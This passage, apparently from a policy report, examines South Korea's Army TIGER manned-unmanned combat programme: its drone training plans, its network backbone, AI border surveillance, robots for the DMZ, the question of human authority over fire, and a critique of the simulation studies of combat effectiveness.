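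The operator's attention is the harder problem, because one person can supervise several machines only if each can run without input for a while. One-to-many control therefore depends on automation like the Arion-SMET's route driving. Hyundai Rotem is working on a way to control an unmanned vehicle, a legged robot and an unmanned tank together.

*Practical suggestions for development of『manned & unmanned complex combat performance plan』* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) drew on Ukraine's experience and recommended first-person-view drones for Army TIGER because operators struggle to judge depth and distance. The pilot sees the view from the drone's camera, which helps with aim, but has to give that one drone full attention. A unit that relies heavily on these drones will therefore still need a lot of pilots.

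The ministry also plans to train all service members on drones, according to Bahk's June report, *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* (2026). Major General Lee Kyung-jin, the Army's policy chief, has said that the Army will award drone qualifications to soldiers in the infantry, armour and other branches rather than create a separate branch for operators. The Army plans to have 50,000 training drones by 2029, enough for one per squad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Army to Equip Soldiers with Drones Like Rifles*. Lee called the target of 500,000 drone warriors "a conceptual and policy term", so it shouldn't be read as a number of qualified operators.

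All this depends on the digital backbone, the common network the Army is developing to connect drones, robots, sensors and command software. The Army will start with small units and extend the network to larger ones. This order makes sense because small units have most of the machines, and a squad's network is much easier to run than a brigade's.

Some related systems are further along. Majumdar's *LIG Nex1 to develop MANET system for South Korea's army* describes a 15.3-billion-won project for brigades and smaller units. In a mobile ad hoc network, or MANET, each radio passes on messages for the others, so messages can take another path when one radio fails. The Army has also received an upgrade to ATCIS, the command system it already uses. Defence Blog's *South Korea fields ATCIS C4I upgrade to Army units* also calls ATCIS a "digital backbone", but the Army's planned network is meant to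 extend to individual drones and robots.

나 and 김 (2024) put reliable links first among their recommendations in *유･무인복합체계(MUM-T) 발전방향에 대한 소고*, a paper from the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses. They argued that video and data must get through in any battlefield conditions, and that the technology should lighten the soldier's workload. A rifleman who has to watch a screen as well as his surroundings may be worse off than before.

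### The border and the Demilitarized Zone

The Army is also using AI to guard the border. Its general outposts, a chain of guard positions near the border, already have electronic surveillance. In April, General Kim said the Army was adding AI to this system in two divisions. According to The Asia Business Daily, he said the AI could instantly tell friend from enemy and that the system would also include robots for surveillance, detection and strikes.

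The planned cut in the front-line guard force depends on this system. Soldiers now guard the fence continuously. Under the plan, AI would detect anything unusual and mobile troops would respond. 송 notes that the ministry will review whether this works at each stage before cutting further. That is sensible, because a smaller force would have fewer people to spare for false alarms and less chance of noticing what the sensors miss.

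The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between the two Koreas, is a harder place to use robots. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean anti-personnel mine injured three South Korean soldiers during an operation near the Military Demarcation Line, which runs through the zone. General Kim then proposed to General Xavier Brunson, the commander of US Forces Korea, sending in robots and drones instead of people. Brunson agreed, and both wanted thorough testing first, according to *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026).

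The case for using a robot is very strong when the main danger is a buried mine. But Kim warned that a drone or robot could stray across the line and set off an unintended incident. A fault that would only lose the Army a robot at Yangpyeong could lead to a confrontation with North Korea here. The armistice also restricts what either side can do in the zone, even in peacetime.

Kim acknowledged gaps in the technology and said the change would take time. The Army is studying safe use with the ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice on the southern side. It is also exploring digital copies of the terrain, where it could test machines before sending them to the border. Tests there can show how a robot behaves when it loses its signal, provided the copy reproduces the right faults.

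### Who decides to fire

In the clearest public examples, a person made the decision. In October, the battalion commander gave the order to fire the mortar, and in February, remote operators directed the K-CEV's guns. Army leaders said in October that they aimed for a force centred on unmanned equipment, with people in command and control.

Human control over the other weapons is less clear. Army Recognition describes the K-CEV's weapon station as having automatic "detection and engagement functions", and its account of the four loitering munitions doesn't mention whether anyone approved each strike. Reports of the October exercise don't identify who authorised the jammer or the laser. General Kim didn't explain how much freedom the border's strike robots would have. None of this shows that a machine fired without human approval, but the commander's decision over the mortar doesn't prove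 that a person approved the use of every other weapon.

The ministry's stages of automation leave open whether a person must approve each attack. 송 discusses this question using an American rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate" human judgment over force. That rule doesn't require a person to approve every attack. 송 cites no Korean equivalent, and it is unclear whether the Army has one for Army TIGER.

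Speed makes the question more pressing. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The debate was about American forces, but the concern applies to any army that combines faster target recognition with fewer operators. When an Arion-SMET's software proposes a target after five seconds, someone watching only that vehicle can check it, but someone supervising six may have to accept the proposal or miss the shot. Hanwha hopes to offer fully autonomous missions by 2035, so the Army may have to decide well before its 2040 deadline what a person must still approve.

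## Testing whether the units fight better

Most of the public evidence on whether an Army TIGER unit would fight better than an ordinary one comes from computer simulations. The most detailed study is *Battalion-Scale Combat Effectiveness Study of Army TIGER Improvement Using AWAM* (2024), by Yoon, You and Kim of the Korea Military Academy. They found that a TIGER battalion performed much better than today's battalion when the enemy had no drones, but its losses rose sharply when the enemy had them.

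### The simulated battalion

AWAM, the Army Weapon Effectiveness Analysis Model, is a South Korean simulation of ground combat at battalion level and below. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses based it on the American model JANUS and adapted it to mountainous terrain. The program tracks each weapon system as it moves, detects targets, fires and takes damage. Woods, rivers and roads affect how fast a unit can move and how far it can see.

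Yoon and colleagues placed one infantry battalion in the mountains and had it attack or defend for eight hours. They ran each scenario 30 times to even out the effects of chance. Higher units gave only the minimum support the battalion needed, which kept the results focused on the battalion.

The modelled battalion had all its planned mobility and networking equipment, in full working order. It had none of the AI tools, because AWAM couldn't represent them well enough. A perfect network makes the battalion look better than a real network would, while the missing AI may make it look worse. The paper credits AI with part of the improvement in finding targets, but AI can't have contributed if the model didn't include it. The extra drones are a much better explanation.

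### Gains against an enemy without drones

Yoon and colleagues first gave the enemy roughly the conventional force it has today. Even with its drones and a perfect network, the Army TIGER battalion identified only about 30% of enemy units, counting any unit it spotted at least once. That was still 1.55 times as many as the old battalion, which identified a little over 19%.

Precision strike, measured as enemy units destroyed per artillery round, improved 2.89 times. The new battalion destroyed about 13 units per 100 rounds in attack and 21 in defence. The paper's proposed explanation is that drones found more targets and the network passed them to the guns at once. In defence, the guns also destroyed 34% of the enemy's most valuable targets, mainly command posts and artillery in the rear, compared with only 9% in attack.

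The new battalion reached its objective within the eight hours when attacking. In defence, it held back 33.78% of the enemy's advance, compared with 2.81% for the old battalion. This twelvefold gain is from a very low base, and it implies that the enemy still covered about two-thirds of the distance. The paper's overall figure for gaining and holding ground, an improvement of 7.58 times, must therefore combine attack and defence.

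The battalion's survival rate in defence was lower than the old battalion's. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to counting each drone as a unit, because the enemy shot down most of the drones. Only 30% of the battalion's reconnaissance assets, which include the drones, survived when attacking and 36% when defending.

The published survival rates don't separate people from machines, so the study can't show whether Army TIGER reduces casualties, which is one of the main reasons for the programme. A unit could have a lower survival rate but fewer deaths if it lost drones instead of vehicles full of soldiers.

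### When the enemy also has drones

Yoon and colleagues then gave the enemy as many drones as the Army TIGER battalion had, with the same capabilities. The table compares the results. The loss-exchange ratio is the enemy's loss rate divided by the battalion's, so a figure above 1 favours the battalion.

| Measure | Attack, enemy without drones | Attack, enemy with drones | Defence, enemy without drones | Defence, enemy with drones |
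|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion's survival rate | 67.41% | 53.29% | 83.60% | 66.13% |
| Battalion's loss rate | 33% | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Loss-exchange ratio | 1.24 | 0.796 | 3.19 | 1.589 |
| Enemy's loss rate (calculated) | 40% | 37% | 52% | 54% |
| Enemy units destroyed per 100 artillery rounds | 12.64 | 11.03 | 20.85 | 16.87 |

The paper doesn't list the enemy's loss rates, but multiplying the battalion's loss rate by the ratio gives a good estimate. In attack without enemy drones, the battalion lost 32.59% of its units and the enemy lost about 40% (32.59 × 1.24). With enemy drones, the battalion lost 46.71% and the enemy about 37% (46.71 × 0.796). So the ratio fell mostly because the battalion's losses rose by 14 percentage points, while the enemy's fell by only about three.

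The pattern is even clearer in defence. The enemy lost about half its force either way, but the battalion's losses doubled.

Even the small change in enemy losses is hard to interpret, because the enemy's drones now count as units too. If the battalion shot down most of the drones, the enemy's other units suffered lighter losses than the total suggests.

The paper interprets the ratio of 0.796 as meaning that the enemy lost 0.796 units for each unit the battalion lost. The ratio compares percentage losses, so this is true only if the two forces are the same size. If the battalion had 100 units and the enemy had 200, the battalion would lose about 47 and the enemy about 74, or roughly 1.6 enemy units for each of its own. If the battalion is the larger force, the enemy loses fewer than 0.796 units for each one the battalion loses. The paper masks the real numbers for security, so outsiders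 can't tell how the two forces compare in size.

Yoon and colleagues warn that they may have overstated the enemy's skill, because they think the enemy lacks much of what drones need: spare ammunition, charged batteries, trained operators and a network to share what the drones see. This caveat is reasonable for 2024 but less so for 2040.

A bigger problem is that the paper gives no results for the old battalion against an enemy with drones. Army TIGER's ratio of below 1 looks bad, but the old battalion might have done worse. The paper concludes that the new battalion is still more effective overall. This may well be true, but the paper needed that comparison to show it.

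The objection that the Army didn't start from the enemy's threat also comes from this study, and Yoon and colleagues hoped simulation would give the programme a firmer basis. But the enemy in their simulation doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is either today's force or today's force with copies of South Korea's planned drones.

### Whether the network can carry the data

The AWAM study assumed a working network, so its results depend partly on whether the Army can build one. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based Future Infantry Brigade Information Distribution Capability Analysis*, estimated how much data a future brigade would send and by what route. They listed the content, size and frequency of each system's messages, then simulated one hour of traffic at each stage of a brigade's move from the rear to the starting point of a counterattack.

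Ground radio needs a clear line of sight between stations, and hills block it. When the team removed the ground links without a clear line of sight, the traffic moved to relay drones and satellites.

| Stage | Ground | Air | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 95% | 5% | almost none |
| During the move | 23% | 66% | 11% |
| After arrival | 70% | 20% | 10% |

A brigade on the move would therefore send two-thirds of its data through relay drones. This fits poorly with the AWAM study, in which the network kept working perfectly even though the enemy shot down most of the battalion's drones. The relay drones might survive better by flying higher or further back, but neither study tested the effect of losing them.

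The simulation shows how much traffic a network would need to handle, but it did not test real radios. Kim and colleagues masked the data rates, writing "000Mbps" for the busiest links. If each zero stands for one digit, peak traffic reached hundreds of megabits per second. The Army's existing tactical network provides between hundreds of kilobits and tens of megabits per second, so it would fall well short.

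Actual demand would probably be higher. The simulation covered only the brigade's preparations for an attack, not the fighting, and modelled units only down to company level. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding platoons, squads and individual soldiers would increase the traffic. The Army plans to start its digital backbone with those small units.

The team did test damage at a larger scale a year later. In *Analysis of Information Distribution Capability of the Army TIGER Corps*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) simulated a corps whose ground relay stations had partly failed under attack. Traffic moved to the other links, with the satellites' share rising from 4% in normal operation to 15% and the air network's from 8% to 13%. Delays grew, but more than 99% of the data still arrived.

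That is encouraging for a network that combines ground, air and satellite links. However, the enemy in this scenario destroyed only ground stations, and the published scenarios include no jamming of the links that replaced them. Late delivery may also make the location of a moving launcher useless, though a supply report would still be useful.

### Two soldiers and two robots

*A Study on the Complementary Direction of the Future Infantry Squad's Structure* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2022) also used AWAM, but to test a single squad. It compared a squad of ten soldiers with a mixed squad of two soldiers and two combat robots. Each squad attacked ten enemy riflemen, once on a plain near Sariwon in North Korea and once in the hills north of Kaesong.

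| Terrain | Attackers | Attackers' casualties | Defenders' casualties | Rounds fired (attackers / defenders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 soldiers | Squad destroyed | No figure given | 186 / 1,207 |
| Plain | 2 soldiers, 2 robots | None | 4 dead, 6 wounded | 184 / 0 |
| Hills | 10 soldiers | 7 wounded, 2 critically | 4 dead, 2 critically wounded | 198 / 160 |
| Hills | 2 soldiers, 2 robots | None | 7 dead, 2 wounded | 151 / 20 |

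The mixed squad won both fights without a casualty. On the plain, its robots opened fire from about 1 km away, and the defenders never fired because their rifles couldn't reach that far. The all-soldier squad did much better in the hills than on the plain because the ground hid its approach.

These results are very weak evidence about combat robots, because AWAM couldn't model them. Lee and colleagues used K21 infantry fighting vehicles instead, removing the cannon ammunition but keeping the armour. The experiment therefore tested whether two armoured vehicles could beat ten men who had rifles but no anti-tank weapons, and the vehicles were very likely to win.

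A robot such as the Arion-SMET is a much lighter machine, and a real North Korean squad might carry rocket launchers or call for support. Lee and colleagues also ran each fight only once, so chance could have affected the casualty counts. They list the substitution and the lack of repeated runs as limits of the study and call for tests in towns and mixed terrain.

### Other ways of measuring

Some researchers have tried to compensate for the equipment missing from AWAM by asking experts. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), experts compare options two at a time, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. *A Basic Study on the Selection of Required Operational Capability* (Lee and Kwon, 2023) used this method to rank what matters in an Army TIGER attack drone. Manoeuvre came first, followed by firepower and intelligence, with protection and sustainment at the bottom. The ranking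 is useful for writing a specification, but it measures expert opinion and can't show how well a drone would perform.

In *A Study on the Combat Effectiveness Analysis Technique of Warrior Platform*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) proposed feeding such weights into AWAM to simulate soldiers with new personal equipment. The method can model things that AWAM doesn't include, but if an expert overestimated a new gunsight, the simulation would overstate its benefit in battle.

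Their references include a 2024 Army Headquarters report on how Army TIGER changes an infantry brigade's capabilities. Its lead author, H. H. Kim, is probably the Kim who co-wrote the AWAM battalion study. The report's results don't appear to be public, so the Army may have better evidence than outsiders can see.

In *A Study on the Application of Mission Engineering*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2024) started from the mission a battalion would have to carry out in 2040. Mission engineering is a US Defense Department method for defining a task, deciding how to measure success and comparing ways of achieving it. The team described a battalion with about as many people as a company has today and a large number of unmanned machines, and expected so many drones and radios in one area that the airwaves would become congested.

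Hwang and colleagues defined the task and its conditions but left the measures of success and the comparison itself to later work. Their approach responds to the complaint about threat-based planning because it asks what the enemy will be able to do. But they had to base their picture of that enemy on press reports, expert opinion and a 2009 study of North Korea's future forces. Anyone outside the intelligence services probably could not do much better, and any simulation of 2040 will be subject to the same uncertainty.

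Newer studies include the disruption that the AWAM studies left out. *A study on AI-based dynamic intelligent mission and collaboration architecture for MUMT* (2026) presents software that reassigns tasks when a machine is damaged or communications get worse. In simulation, mission success stayed higher with this software than with two other AI methods. Because the simulation compared algorithms, it doesn't show whether a mixed unit beats an ordinary one. *A Mission Engineering Based Evaluation Index for Defense Drone Effectiveness* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a cyberattack reduces a drone's chance of completing its mission. An Army TIGER study could use such a measure.

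Researchers have not yet settled on a method for comparing manned-unmanned concepts. These studies use loss rates, data flows, expert weights and mission success, and a score on one doesn't convert into a score on another. Comparing their results would give an Army planner little help in choosing between more relay drones and more armed robots.

### From demonstrations to real tests

Field exercises could supply some of the missing evidence, but no results from the Army's test units appear to be public. In July 2026, on the day the mixed squad was launched, Seoul Shinmun reported that the Army had verified its new way of fighting. The trial had barely begun, so this can only mean that the squad went through the planned steps.

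The October exercise at Yangpyeong was also a demonstration, against what Bahk called simulated enemy positions. An army should hold demonstrations before trying anything harder. They can show that a drone's video reaches the command post, that crews can operate the machines in the right order, and that vehicles can handle the terrain. If someone times the exercise and counts the operators, a demonstration can also show whether the new method saves time or people.

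A simulated position doesn't move when a drone finds it, whereas a real defender would move, put out decoys, hide from the cameras, jam the radio links and aim at the operators. To find out whether a mixed unit can still win, the Army would need an opposing force that has drones and jammers and is free to choose its own tactics. Umpires would have to take destroyed machines out of the exercise so that commanders carried on without them. The combat training centre at Inje would be an obvious place to do this.

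The Army would also need an ordinary unit to fight the same opponent on the same ground several times. Otherwise, as in the AWAM study, it would have a result for the new unit but nothing to compare it with. The Army should record soldier casualties separately from lost machines, and its count of people should include the operators and repair crews behind the front.

The company-sized trial planned for 2027 is the next good opportunity to test whether the units fight better. A company is small enough to repeat the same fight many times, but large enough to reveal the shortage of operators. If the Army published the results, even only as percentages like those of Yoon and colleagues, outsiders could check the simulations against a real trial without learning how many drones a company has.
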